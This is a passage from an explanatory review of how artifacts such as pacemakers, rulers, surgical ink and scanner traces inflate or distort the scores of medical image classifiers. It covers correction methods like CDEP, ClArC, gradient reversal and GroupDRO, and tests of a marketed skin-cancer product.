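CheXpert has a similar link between pacemakers and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Patients with serious heart disease are more likely to have a pacemaker, whose dense metal stands out on a radiograph.

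An image generator can learn the link between cardiomegaly and pacemakers. In a *PRISM* (2025) experiment, a generator told to remove cardiomegaly from a radiograph also removed the pacemaker. When told to remove a pleural effusion from an image that also showed cardiomegaly, it left the pacemaker in place.

Weng and colleagues labelled pacemakers in CheXpert and built training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with cardiomegaly had a pacemaker. At 50%, there was no link between pacemakers and cardiomegaly. They tested each network on images with the same skew as its training set and on a balanced set. They then used an image generator to erase the pacemakers and measured how much the predicted probability of cardiomegaly changed. They did the same for drains and pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14.

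| Device | Diseased training images with device | AUC, same skew | AUC, balanced | Change in predicted probability when device erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 |
| Drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.01 |
| Drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 |

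At 75% skew, the networks scored 9 points higher for pacemakers and 14 points higher for drains on the skewed test than on the balanced one. These differences are unusually direct estimates of the inflation because Weng and colleagues set the strength of the link themselves. The estimates apply only to that skew, and the training sets were small (1,395 images for pacemakers and 2,771 for drains). Other features that accompany the devices could also have contributed to the differences.

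Erasing the pacemaker confirmed that the skewed networks used it. Erasing the drain had surprisingly little effect, even on the network trained on images in which every pneumothorax had a drain. Adding a drain to images without one had a larger effect, raising that network's predicted probability by 0.22 on average. The generator may not have removed the drains completely, because a drain is a thin tube that can cross much of the chest.

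Pahde and colleagues used 28,878 CheXpert images with the pacemaker labels from Weng and colleagues. When they grouped the cardiomegaly images by the relevance of a VGG16 network's inner neurons, the images with pacemakers formed a distinct cluster. They also found pacemakers in images that had no pacemaker label, so even a large metal device is easy to miss when labelling thousands of radiographs. They did not report accuracy separately for patients with and without pacemakers. Now that the labels exist, doing so would be a useful next step.

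### A change in brightness

Pahde and colleagues measured the effect of a controlled artifact by testing networks on the same images with and without it. They brightened 10% of the cardiomegaly images and no others, trained three networks, and tested them on the original test set and on a copy with every image brightened.

| Network | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, all brightened | False alarms, normal | False alarms, all brightened |
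|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 9% | 73% |
| VGG16 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 7% | 58% |
| Vision transformer | 0.80 | 0.25 | 12% | 97% |

*False alarms are the share of images without cardiomegaly that the network labels "cardiomegaly".*

The vision transformer labelled almost every brightened image as cardiomegaly. Its accuracy on them was 0.25, so only about a quarter of the test images actually showed cardiomegaly. A program that always answered "no cardiomegaly" would then score at least 0.75, so the transformer's accuracy of 0.81 before brightening was not very impressive.

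As with the black frames and timestamps, the fall from 0.81 to 0.42 doesn't measure how much brightness raised the original score. If brightness were linked to cardiomegaly in a test set as it was in the training data, about 2.5% of the images would be brightened cardiomegaly cases, so the artifact could add at most about 2.5 points of accuracy.

Unusual brightness might also disturb a network that never learned the link, as dark corners did. Brightness is one of the few artifacts researchers can stratify by without manual labelling, because a computer can measure it.

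### Traces of the hospital and scanner

Some cues are not objects that an annotator could list. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on radiographs from two institutions. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) reports that these classifiers did not generalise well to a third. In this case, mentioned earlier, a metal token could reveal the hospital.

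Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 radiographs, and pneumonia is present in 300 from one and 20 from the other. A program that recognises only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.76 on the combined images, but 0.50 within either hospital. An overall AUC higher than the AUC at every individual hospital is therefore a warning sign that the program may be relying on the hospital to predict pneumonia.

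Pedersen and colleagues' results contain a real example, with scanners instead of hospitals. In their PadChest test set, 78 of the 82 pneumothoraces came from a Philips scanner and only 4 from an Imaging Dynamics scanner, while the negative images were split almost evenly. A classifier that recognised only the scanner would have an AUC of 0.73. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.875 overall, but 0.801 on the Philips images and 0.852 on the Imaging Dynamics images. The average of these two AUCs, weighted by the number of positive-negative pairs, was about 0.80, so the difference between scanners may have added around 0.07 to the overall AUC.

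The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few pneumothoraces. The classifier may also have used something correlated with the scanner, such as the letter "R" on the Imaging Dynamics images or differences between the patients sent to each machine. Cardiomegaly was about equally common on both scanners, and its overall AUC of 0.905 lay between the two scanners' scores, as we would expect if knowing the scanner helped little in predicting it.

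DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found in 2021 that COVID-19 classifiers used the patient's position during the scan as a shortcut, according to Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. Very ill patients often have their radiographs taken in bed, so position can indicate how sick someone is without showing what they have. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that testing on external data is not enough to show that a model is reliable. If other hospitals also image their sickest patients in bed, the shortcut will work there too.

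Networks can also extract information that radiologists don't normally look for. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks to identify a patient's sex from a chest radiograph with an AUC of 0.96, and age with an AUC above 0.90. Age can be a useful cue because older people have a higher risk of pneumonia, but a network that relies on it may do badly where the age pattern differs from that in the training data.

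Researchers trained networks on thousands of knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The predictions were better than chance, although nothing in a knee should reveal either habit. Sex, age or the clinic where the patient had the X-ray could all be related to diet, and a network might combine several such traces. With no single object to label, researchers can't simply compare images with and without the artifact. They could compare patients of the same sex and similar age at the same clinic, but only if the dataset records those facts.

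The main limit of stratified evaluation is that it depends on recorded attributes. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the information needed to define the groups is often incomplete or unavailable. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that splitting by recorded attributes misses unrecorded differences in the image signal.

Automatic grouping can sometimes help people notice artifacts they had not thought to look for. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered pneumothorax images by their network's internal features and compared the clusters with the most and fewest errors. Drains were present in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On radiographs of bones, the same method did not separate images with metal implants from the rest. Images with implants made up 29% of the high-error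 cluster and 26% of the low-error one, even though the network recognised abnormal images with implants much more reliably than abnormal images in general.

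## Attempts to stop models from using artifacts

Researchers have tried to train networks that ignore rulers and patches, and to repair networks that already use them. They mainly want safer models, but their experiments also provide evidence about benchmark scores. If a correction stops a network from using a shortcut, the network's score should fall on a benchmark where the shortcut helps and rise on images where the shortcut misleads it. The fall on the benchmark is then an estimate of how much the shortcut had raised the score.

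A lower benchmark score after a correction does not by itself show that the model has stopped using an artifact, because any damage to a network also lowers its score. In the invented example below, two corrections each lower AUC on the benchmark by five points.

| Network | Benchmark | Images where the artifact has no link to the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Correction A | 0.85 | 0.82 |
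| Correction B | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The result for correction A is consistent with a shortcut worth about five points. Correction B made the network worse on both tests, so it probably removed real signs of disease. Bissoto and colleagues warned in 2020 that aiming only for a lower score leads to trivial solutions. A network that guesses at random, for example, uses no shortcuts. The five points are an estimate, which would be too high if correction A also removed useful information and too low if the network still used part of the shortcut.

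### Editing the training images

The most direct correction is to remove the artifact from the training images and retrain the network. Nauta and colleagues did this for the coloured patches in their ISIC Archive download, with the same inpainting program they had used to edit the test images.

| Test images | Measure | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | Sensitivity | 0.902 | 0.868 |
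| Full test set | Specificity | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Benign, never had a patch | Specificity | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| Benign, patch painted out | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

For the network trained without patches, the average of sensitivity and specificity fell by about half a point on the full test set and rose by just under a point when the patched images were left out. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but the changes are tiny. Painting the patches out of the test images had lowered the original network's specificity by about 10 points. The two results are compatible because the original network relied on the patch for many of its answers, but a network trained without patches could classify most of the same moles correctly in another way.

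The retrained network may have learned a new shortcut. It correctly classified 99.3% of the benign lesions whose patches had been painted out, but only 58.6% of those that never had a patch. The painted skin itself could be a cue, since in training it appeared only beside benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues saw little evidence for this, partly because the network did equally well on the same images with their patches intact. They also noted that painting a random ellipse over other images affected the retrained and original networks similarly. But in their results, the ellipse lowered sensitivity by 7.5 points in the retrained network and 3.2 in the original, and raised specificity by 4.6 and 2.2 points respectively. The retrained network therefore probably linked painted skin with benign lesions to some extent.

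Pasting patches into malignant images still cut the sensitivity of a network trained without them from 0.839 to 0.512. The researchers suggested that the patches made its predictions unreliable because it had never seen one in training. Removing an artifact from the training images stops a network from learning to link it to the diagnosis, but doesn't teach the network to ignore it.

### Penalising attention to the artifact

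Rieger and colleagues left the patches in the training images and penalised the network for using them. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits the network's raw score for a diagnosis into two parts as the image passes through the layers. One part, β, is the contribution of a chosen region, and the other is everything else. Training then minimises

loss = classification error + λ × |β − target|,

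added up over the images and regions. The target is the contribution that the region ought to make, which for a patch is zero. In a simplified example, if a patch adds 2 to the score for "benign" and λ is 0.5, the penalty is 1. The network can reduce it only by giving the patch less influence. A larger λ enforces this more strictly, but may make the network worse at diagnosis.

The table gives the average AUCs over three runs. It includes an older method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which penalises the network if small changes to the pixels inside the patch would change its prediction.

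| Training | AUC, images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.86 |

With CDEP, the AUC rose slightly on both tests, so this experiment gives no sign that the patch shortcut had inflated the AUC. This agrees with the small changes after retraining on painted images. Neither test shows how the CDEP network would classify a melanoma with a patch beside it, because the download contains no such image.

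RRR lowered both scores, like correction B in the invented example. Rieger and colleagues concluded that penalising gradients makes it harder for a model to learn relevant features. They also explained that memory limits forced them to use small batches and a low learning rate, and kept them from trying a wider range of settings. RRR may have done badly because of these limits, and it did much better in later experiments by Pahde and colleagues.

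### Changing internal activations

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that work on a network's internal activations. They represent the artifact by its concept activation vector **h**. Researchers need to label which images contain the artifact, but not where it is, so the methods can also correct for artifacts with no specific location, such as a change in brightness.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) needs no further training. Whenever the network processes an image *x*, the method replaces the layer's activations **a**(*x*) with

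**a**′(*x*) = **a**(*x*) − λ(*x*) **h**.

If **h** has length 1, one choice for λ(*x*) is **h** · **a**(*x*) minus the average of that product over images without the artifact. Every image then has the same value along **h**.

In the earlier example with two neurons, the vector based on the difference in averages pointed along neuron 1, whose average was 3 in images without a ruler. P-ClArC would therefore set neuron 1 to 3 in every image. This changes an image with a ruler and no hair from (5, 1) to (3, 1), as intended. But it also changes images without a ruler, from (5, 5) to (3, 5) if they have hair and from (1, 1) to (3, 1) if they don't. If neuron 1 also helps with the diagnosis, the network gets worse on clean images, which Pahde and colleagues call "collateral damage". Reactive P-ClArC limits the damage by editing only some images, for example those in which the vector detects the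 artifact.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) trains the network further with an added penalty,

penalty = (rate at which the output changes as the activations move along **h**)².

In the earlier TCAV example, two networks had rates of 1.0 and 0.04 but the same TCAV score of 1. Their penalties would be 1 and 0.0016, so the penalty, unlike the TCAV score, reflects the size of the effect.

Pahde and colleagues applied these methods and RRR to the networks they had trained with inserted artifacts: a black frame on melanomas, a timestamp on diseased endoscopy images, and extra brightness on radiographs showing an enlarged heart. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy on clean images and the second is accuracy with the artifact in every image. The uncorrected networks were given the same extra training, but without a penalty, so their accuracies differ slightly from some given earlier.

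| Artifact and network | Uncorrected | RRR | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Reactive P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, VGG16 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.84 / 0.59 |
| Frame, ResNet50 | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.60 |
| Frame, vision transformer | 0.81 / 0.27 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.81 / 0.30 | 0.81 / 0.30 |
| Timestamp, VGG16 | 0.97 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.97 / 0.89 |
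| Timestamp, ResNet50 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.97 / 0.82 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.92 |
| Timestamp, vision transformer | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Brightness, VGG16 | 0.83 / 0.53 | – | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| Brightness, ResNet50 | 0.81 / 0.44 | – | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| Brightness, vision transformer | 0.80 / 0.25 | – | 0.80 / 0.31 | 0.80 / 0.32 | 0.80 / 0.32 |

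*RRR needs the location of the artifact, so it has no results for brightness.*

RR-ClArC worked well on ResNet50. It almost closed the gap for timestamps and brightness, raised accuracy on framed skin images from 0.28 to 0.76, and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most a point. P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images far more. On VGG16 it raised accuracy on framed images from 0.25 to 0.58 but halved accuracy on clean ones, from 0.85 to 0.42, and a test that used only framed images would have shown only the improvement.

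The loss from 0.85 to 0.42 doesn't measure inflation, because the clean images had no inserted frame that could have helped the original network.

The ClArC methods barely helped the vision transformer. With RR-ClArC, its measured sensitivity to the frame's vector fell from 1.47 to zero, but its accuracy on framed images rose only from 0.27 to 0.31. The transformer was presumably using information about the frame that the vector did not capture. Someone who measured only the sensitivity to the vector would have concluded that the correction had worked completely.

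P-ClArC did better on the heart recordings, where the artifact was a burst of static noise. It reduced false positives on noisy recordings from 43% to 2%, with no loss of accuracy on clean ones. RR-ClArC reduced false positives to 9%, and RRR only to 32%. No method was best in every case, so researchers would have to test several on each network and artifact.

The conditions also favoured the methods, because Pahde and colleagues had inserted the artifacts themselves and knew exactly which images contained them and where. When RRR used masks computed from heatmaps instead of exact masks, ResNet50's accuracy on framed images was 0.43 or 0.44 instead of 0.51, though VGG16 lost at most three percentage points. They report no corrected accuracies for the natural rulers, patches, pacemakers or insertion tubes, for which the labels are less complete. It is therefore uncertain how well these methods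 would work on the artifacts that could have affected published scores.

### Unlearning with reversed gradients

Gradient reversal trains a network to lose information about an artifact. The early layers, which extract features from the image, feed a classifier for the diagnosis and a separate detector for the artifact. The detector learns to find the artifact in the features, while the early layers learn to make it fail. With a learning rate η, each training step changes the weights as follows:

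detector weights ← detector weights − η × gradient of artifact error

early weights ← early weights − η × (gradient of diagnosis error − μ × gradient of artifact error)

The minus sign before μ in the second line pushes the early layers towards features from which the detector can't recognise the artifact. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues used a version of this approach called Learning Not to Learn, with μ = 0.3 and one detector for each of their seven artifacts. They trained each network normally for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), then added the detectors and trained for another 100.

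To test the result, Bissoto and colleagues built a trap set, a training and test split in which artifacts correlate with the diagnosis in opposite directions. If rulers appear more often with melanoma in the training images, they appear more often with benign lesions in the test images, so a network that relies on rulers will do badly on the test. In the strongest split reported in their 2022 paper, the correlation between rulers and melanoma is 0.35 in the training images and −0.34 in the test images. The correlation did not reverse for every artifact, since patches were more common with benign lesions in both sets.

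The table gives the AUCs from 2020 for networks trained on the trap set. The Atlas columns show results for the separate teaching collection, which has both dermoscopic images and ordinary clinical photographs. "Uniform surroundings" refers to the averaged background used in the masking experiments.

| Network | Correction | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
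| ResNet18 | None | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet18 | Uniform surroundings | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| ResNet18 | Gradient reversal | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inception-v4 | None | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inception-v4 | Uniform surroundings | 0.558 | 0.724 | – |
| ResNet152 | Gradient reversal | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

Most of the trap results are close to chance. The uncorrected ResNet18 scored below chance, as expected of a network that relies on artifacts whose correlation with the diagnosis has reversed. Gradient reversal raised its AUC by about 7 points on the trap test, 4 on the dermoscopic Atlas images and 2 on the clinical photographs. The Atlas gains are more persuasive than the trap gain because the Atlas images were not arranged to penalize the use of artifacts. But each gain is only about one or two times the variation between the five data splits.

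The ResNet152 results are harder to interpret because the table has no uncorrected ResNet152. A corrected ResNet152 had an AUC of 0.701 on the clinical photographs, well above the uncorrected Inception-v4's 0.634, but the difference could come from the type of network. Uniform surroundings gave both networks that used them their best trap results but lowered their scores on the dermoscopic Atlas images. A better score on a trap set therefore doesn't guarantee a better score on images from elsewhere.

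Bissoto and colleagues concluded that current methods were not ready to solve the problem. They also reported no benefit from training on the larger ISIC 2019 dataset with artifact labels from their detectors, attaching the detectors to later layers, or making the detectors deeper.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei objected that using all seven detectors at once made it impossible to tell whether some worked and others did harm. They corrected for one artifact at a time and also tried a method called Turning a Blind Eye, which trains the features so that the detector is as undecided as possible. For a detector that chooses between "ruler" and "no ruler", its confusion loss is

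confusion loss = −½ (ln *p*(ruler) + ln *p*(no ruler)).

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the detector is 50% sure of its answer, and rises to 1.20 when it is 90% sure. The networks were trained on data with the exaggerated links between artifacts and melanoma described earlier. They were then tested on photographs from Heidelberg of the same lesions with and without surgical ink, and on copies of the ink-free photographs with rulers pasted in.

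| Correction | AUC, images with ink | AUC, images with rulers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Gradient reversal (Learning Not to Learn) | 0.957 | 0.874 |
| Confusion loss (Turning a Blind Eye) | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Confusion loss with gradient reversal | 0.949 | 0.958 |

Every network had an AUC of at least 0.99 on the plain images, so the corrections barely reduced performance there, and they recovered much of the loss caused by ink and rulers. This is better evidence than a trap set alone, because each lesion appears with and without the artifact. It supports the objection that the failure in 2020 was partly due to the experiment's design. But these networks had only one exaggerated link to unlearn at a time, and it involved an artifact that a person can easily see and label.

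Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also tried to remove traces of the camera, using each image's dimensions as a stand-in for the camera that took it. This time they trained on the unaltered ISIC images. With the ResNeXt-101 network, the confusion loss raised the AUC on four of five test sets, including a gain from 0.768 to 0.857 on clinical photographs from the Asan collection. With ResNet-101, it lowered the AUC on all five. One of the paper's tables compares the corrected ResNeXt-101 with the baseline of a different network, which makes the gain on Asan look like 38 points instead of 9.

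When the artifact and the disease are correlated, even a perfect version of these methods can penalise the network for recognising the disease. Like the linear probe discussed earlier, the detector can predict rulers from features that only distinguish melanomas from moles, and the reversed gradient then penalises the network for using those features. Making rulers equally common in both classes before training would avoid this, but it means discarding or repeating some images.

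Feature disentanglement keeps the artifact information but tries to separate it from the diagnostic information. It divides the network's features into a part for each and trains the two parts to share as little information as possible. Müller and Berens compared such methods in 2026, using data that included CheXpert radiographs. The correlation between artifact and diagnosis limits these methods too, because the two parts can't be fully independent unless researchers first balance the data.

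### Training across groups defined by artifacts

In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues stopped trying to remove information about artifacts and changed which errors mattered most in training. They divided the ISIC 2019 images into groups by diagnosis and by which of the seven artifacts were present. Seven artifacts allow 128 combinations, or 256 with the two diagnoses, and more than 90 of these groups contained training images. They then used group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), which minimises

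risk = the highest average loss in any group,

where ordinary training minimises the average over all images. Suppose rulers help a network on 900 images, where its average loss is 0.1, and mislead it on 100 others, where its loss is 2.0. The overall average is only 0.29, so ordinary training has little reason to change. GroupDRO works on the 2.0, and the network can lower it only by relying less on rulers.

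They combined this with NoiseCrop, which changes only the test images. It replaces the skin around the lesion with random noise and enlarges the lesion to fill the picture. On the strongest trap set, the AUCs were:

| Method | Trap test AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.58 |
| Ordinary training, NoiseCrop on test images | just over 0.72 |
| GroupDRO | 0.68 |
| GroupDRO, NoiseCrop on test images | 0.74 |

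Bissoto and colleagues also list 0.54 for their 2020 gradient-reversal method, but that figure comes from a different network trained on the smaller 2018 dataset, so it doesn't show that gradient reversal is worse than ordinary training.

The ordinary network gained about 14 points without retraining. It must have learned useful signs from the lesions despite the misleading artifacts in its training data, and the artifacts in the test images had overridden those signs. In this case, strong shortcuts did not keep the network from learning other signs, contrary to what earlier researchers had suspected.

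GroupDRO and NoiseCrop both lowered the score when the training and test images came from an ordinary random split. Bissoto and colleagues suggested that the harm could be illusory, because a network that exploits biases does better on images from the same source. We would expect such a drop if the benchmark score had been inflated, but NoiseCrop also removes the lesion's size and the surrounding skin, which can be real evidence. To show that the lost accuracy came from biases, the methods would need to raise the score on images from other sources.

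Those gains were uneven. On PH2, a set of 200 dermoscopic images, GroupDRO beat ordinary training at every level of bias in the training data. On the clinical photographs from the Atlas, it helped only when the bias was strong, and on the dermoscopic Atlas images it did not help at all. Adding NoiseCrop gave a consistent advantage on PAD-UFES-20, a set of clinical photographs, but lowered scores on the other three test sets. The paper's claim of improvement on three of four test sets therefore combines results from two versions of the method. The fall on the random split and the rise on PH2 are some evidence that artifacts inflate ordinary ISIC scores, but the lack of a gain on the dermoscopic Atlas images weakens that evidence.

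Bissoto and colleagues attributed the uneven results to the artifacts in each collection. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink, both common enough in the training images for a network to learn to ignore. They also proposed that NoiseCrop did badly on the other collections because it removed unlabelled cues in the surroundings that the ordinary networks were still using. If so, the ordinary networks' scores were too optimistic even on outside images. But NoiseCrop could also have done badly because it removed legitimate context, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations. GroupDRO can balance only the artifacts that someone has labelled, and even a label such as "ruler" may be too broad, because the rulers in the Atlas differ in style from those in the ISIC images.

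## Tests on a marketed product and on images from new clinics

Researchers built most of the networks discussed so far for experiments, but two studies from Heidelberg University tested software already approved for patients. The later study identifies it as Moleanalyzer pro, from the German company FotoFinder. The product's manual (FotoFinder, 2024) describes a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a lesion resembles malignant ones, with 0.5 or more counting as conspicuous. The score is meant to give dermatologists additional information when deciding whether to take a biopsy.

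### Surgical ink

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 107 nevi and 23 melanomas with and without violet marks from a surgical skin marker. They made a third set by cropping the marked photographs by hand to remove the ink.

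| Images of the same 130 lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Nevi flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink on the skin | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. This is unusually clear evidence that a network responds to an artifact, because the lesions were the same and the ink was real, so no generated skin or pasted edge could have caused the change.

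The AUC fell much less than the specificity, so the ink mostly raised the scores of nevi and melanomas together. If every photograph had ink, a higher threshold would recover much of the lost specificity. But a clinic will have both marked and unmarked moles, and a threshold that suits one group will be wrong for the other. At a clinic that checks 1,000 moles, 20 of them melanomas, the measured specificities imply about 156 false alarms if no moles are marked and 531 if all are.

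Doctors often draw on the skin around a mole because they already plan to remove it. If the ink raises the mole's score, the score would seem to confirm their decision, even though it is partly a result of that decision.

The cropped images gave better results than the images that never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the marks. It also enlarged the lesion and cut away other surroundings. The 51-point difference between the marked and cropped images therefore overstates the effect of the ink, which is the 38-point difference between the first two rows.

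Winkler and colleagues suggested that ink might have been more common in the melanoma images used for training. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the network might instead react to any dark blue or violet area, as Pewton and colleagues' network reacted to dark corners that were absent from its training images. Counting the ink marks in the training images by diagnosis would help settle this, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that the model and its training data are proprietary. Their own experiment, which exaggerated the link between ink and melanoma, shows that such a link is enough to cause the problem, but not that it did so in the product.

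### Scale bars

In the second study, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) used Moleanalyzer pro, which by then had been trained on more than 150,000 images. They again had 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, but this time they added the marks digitally, superimposing six scale bars from different manufacturers to make six altered copies of each image.

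Without a scale bar, sensitivity was 87.0%, specificity 87.9% and AUC 0.953. With the bars, sensitivity stayed between 87.0% and 95.7%, but four of the six bars lowered specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network flagged every nevus.

Only two of the bars significantly lowered the AUC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is close to chance. A uniform rise in scores would not have lowered the AUC, so these two bars must have disrupted how the network assessed the lesions. The other two harmful bars may have mainly raised scores above the threshold.

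The large differences between the bars suggest that the network responds to specific features of a ruler rather than to its presence alone. These could include the thickness of the lines, their position, or their resemblance to a scale from a particular microscope in the training data. A test with a single ruler design could easily have missed the problem.

The bars were digital, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei report that the Heidelberg researchers found no statistically significant difference between superimposed and real rulers. The small number of melanomas is a more serious weakness. Each one accounts for more than four percentage points of sensitivity, so neither study could rule out a moderate drop in cancer detection.

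Dark corners affected the product's performance less. In a later test on 233 lesions, small and medium artificial dark corners had little effect. Large ones lowered specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, while the AUC stayed at about 0.96.

Like the tests with a frame or timestamp in every image, these experiments don't measure how much artifacts had inflated the product's reported accuracy. The network did well on the baseline images, which had no ink or bars, so it did not need these marks to recognise most of the lesions.

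### What the manufacturer tells doctors

The Heidelberg researchers advised doctors to avoid skin markings in images intended for a network, and to avoid scale bars unless something counteracts their effect. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei considered it unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits. The advice about ink seems practical, because a doctor can photograph the mole before marking it, but scale bars are harder to avoid when the scale is built into the lens.

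In its June 2024 manual, FotoFinder now tells doctors not to use the AI score on hairy skin or within 30 mm of contaminations or markings such as tattoos, which rules out the situation in the ink experiment. It is unclear whether the experiment prompted this rule. The manual also lists requesting a score for an image with body hair or a visible tattoo as foreseeable misuse, so the company expects some doctors to do this.

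The manual does not list scale bars as a contraindication. One of FotoFinder's own lenses has a glass tube with a scale that shows in the image, and the manual explains how to measure with it. The manual says to treat scores from manually calibrated images "with reservations", which would cover images measured this way, but that warning may concern the magnification more than the scale. FotoFinder may have trained the current network to ignore this scale. Repeating the 2021 experiment on the current version would show whether the network ignores it.

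The company also states in the manual that the training images came from people with Fitzpatrick skin types I to III, the lighter half of a six-point scale. It tells doctors not to use the score for darker skin because it has not assessed how well the score performs on such skin.

The online version offers a heatmap, which FotoFinder describes on its *Moleanalyzer pro* page as a way to see whether artifacts influenced the score. A bright patch over an ink mark would be a good reason to take another photograph. A heatmap without such a patch is weaker evidence that the mark had no effect, because heatmaps changed little when Pahde and colleagues made a network less dependent on an inserted frame. Comparing scores from photographs with and without the mark would be a more direct check.

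### The ISIC 2019 challenge

In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the results of the 2019 ISIC challenge. In the image-only task, 64 teams submitted 129 sets of predictions for the same 8,238 test images. The best entry had a balanced accuracy of 63.6% overall.

The best balanced accuracy was 82.0% on the test images from the HAM10000 group and 58.8% on those from Barcelona. Barcelona had supplied about half of the training images, so the drop did not come from testing at a new hospital. Its test images were meant to be closer to everyday practice, with more variation in quality, and they included diagnoses that were absent from training. Across all entries, the median balanced accuracy was 68% on the HAM10000 images and 42% on the Barcelona images. Leaving out the untrained diagnoses raised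 the Barcelona median to 49%, so they explain about 7 of the 26 points.

The results by source are more informative. The table shows the average share of nevi and melanomas that the top 25 entries classified correctly. The external group appears to contain the images from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina.

| Source of the test images | Source used in training | Nevi correct | Melanomas correct |
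|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | Yes | 74% | 70% |
| Queensland practice | Yes | 73% | 68% |
| Vienna, current database | Yes | 88% | 71% |
| Vienna, scanned slides | Yes | 90% | 100% |
| Vienna, MoleMax follow-up system | Yes | 99% | 0% |
| External group | No | 92% | 75% |

A shortcut based on the camera would produce the MoleMax result. Nearly all the training images from that system showed nevi, and the top entries classified every MoleMax melanoma in the test set as a nevus.

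Another possible explanation is that the MoleMax melanomas were early ones that looked like nevi, since doctors used MoleMax to follow moles over time. There were probably very few of these melanomas, because results of exactly 0% and 100% are unlikely in large groups. Photographing such melanomas with a different camera and running the networks again would distinguish between the two explanations.

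The networks scored higher on the external group than on the images from Barcelona, although they had trained on images from Barcelona and none from those countries. A new source can contain easier lesions, so a good external score does not by itself show that a network has learned to ignore the artifacts in its training data.

### Pen marks in the challenge images

Medical students also labelled pen marks in the challenge images, so Combalia and colleagues could report the networks' answers separately for images with and without them. This comparison helps check whether the Heidelberg finding also holds for networks trained on public data.

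| True diagnosis | Called melanoma: no pen | Called melanoma: pen | Called benign keratosis: no pen | Called benign keratosis: pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 71% | 53% | 4% | 5% |
| Nevus | 8% | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| Benign keratosis | 11% | 13% | 57% | 41% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 2% | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Not in the training data | 8% | 7% | 9% | 23% |

*Average answers of the top 25 entries.*

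These networks recognised marked melanomas much less often than unmarked ones, whereas we would expect the opposite if they treated ink as a sign of melanoma. This fits the near-zero correlation between ink and melanoma that Bissoto and colleagues found in ISIC 2019, and suggests that not all networks trained on skin images have the product's problem with ink.

The last two columns are relevant to the skin-marker cluster that Pahde and colleagues found among benign keratoses. Carcinomas and untrained lesions with pen marks were more likely to be mistaken for benign keratoses, as we would expect if networks had linked pen marks with that diagnosis. But real keratoses with pen marks were recognised less often, which doesn't fit that explanation. The images with and without pen marks show different lesions, and some of the groups may be small, so these figures are much weaker evidence than photographs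 of the same mole with and without ink.

### Unfamiliar diagnoses and dermatologists

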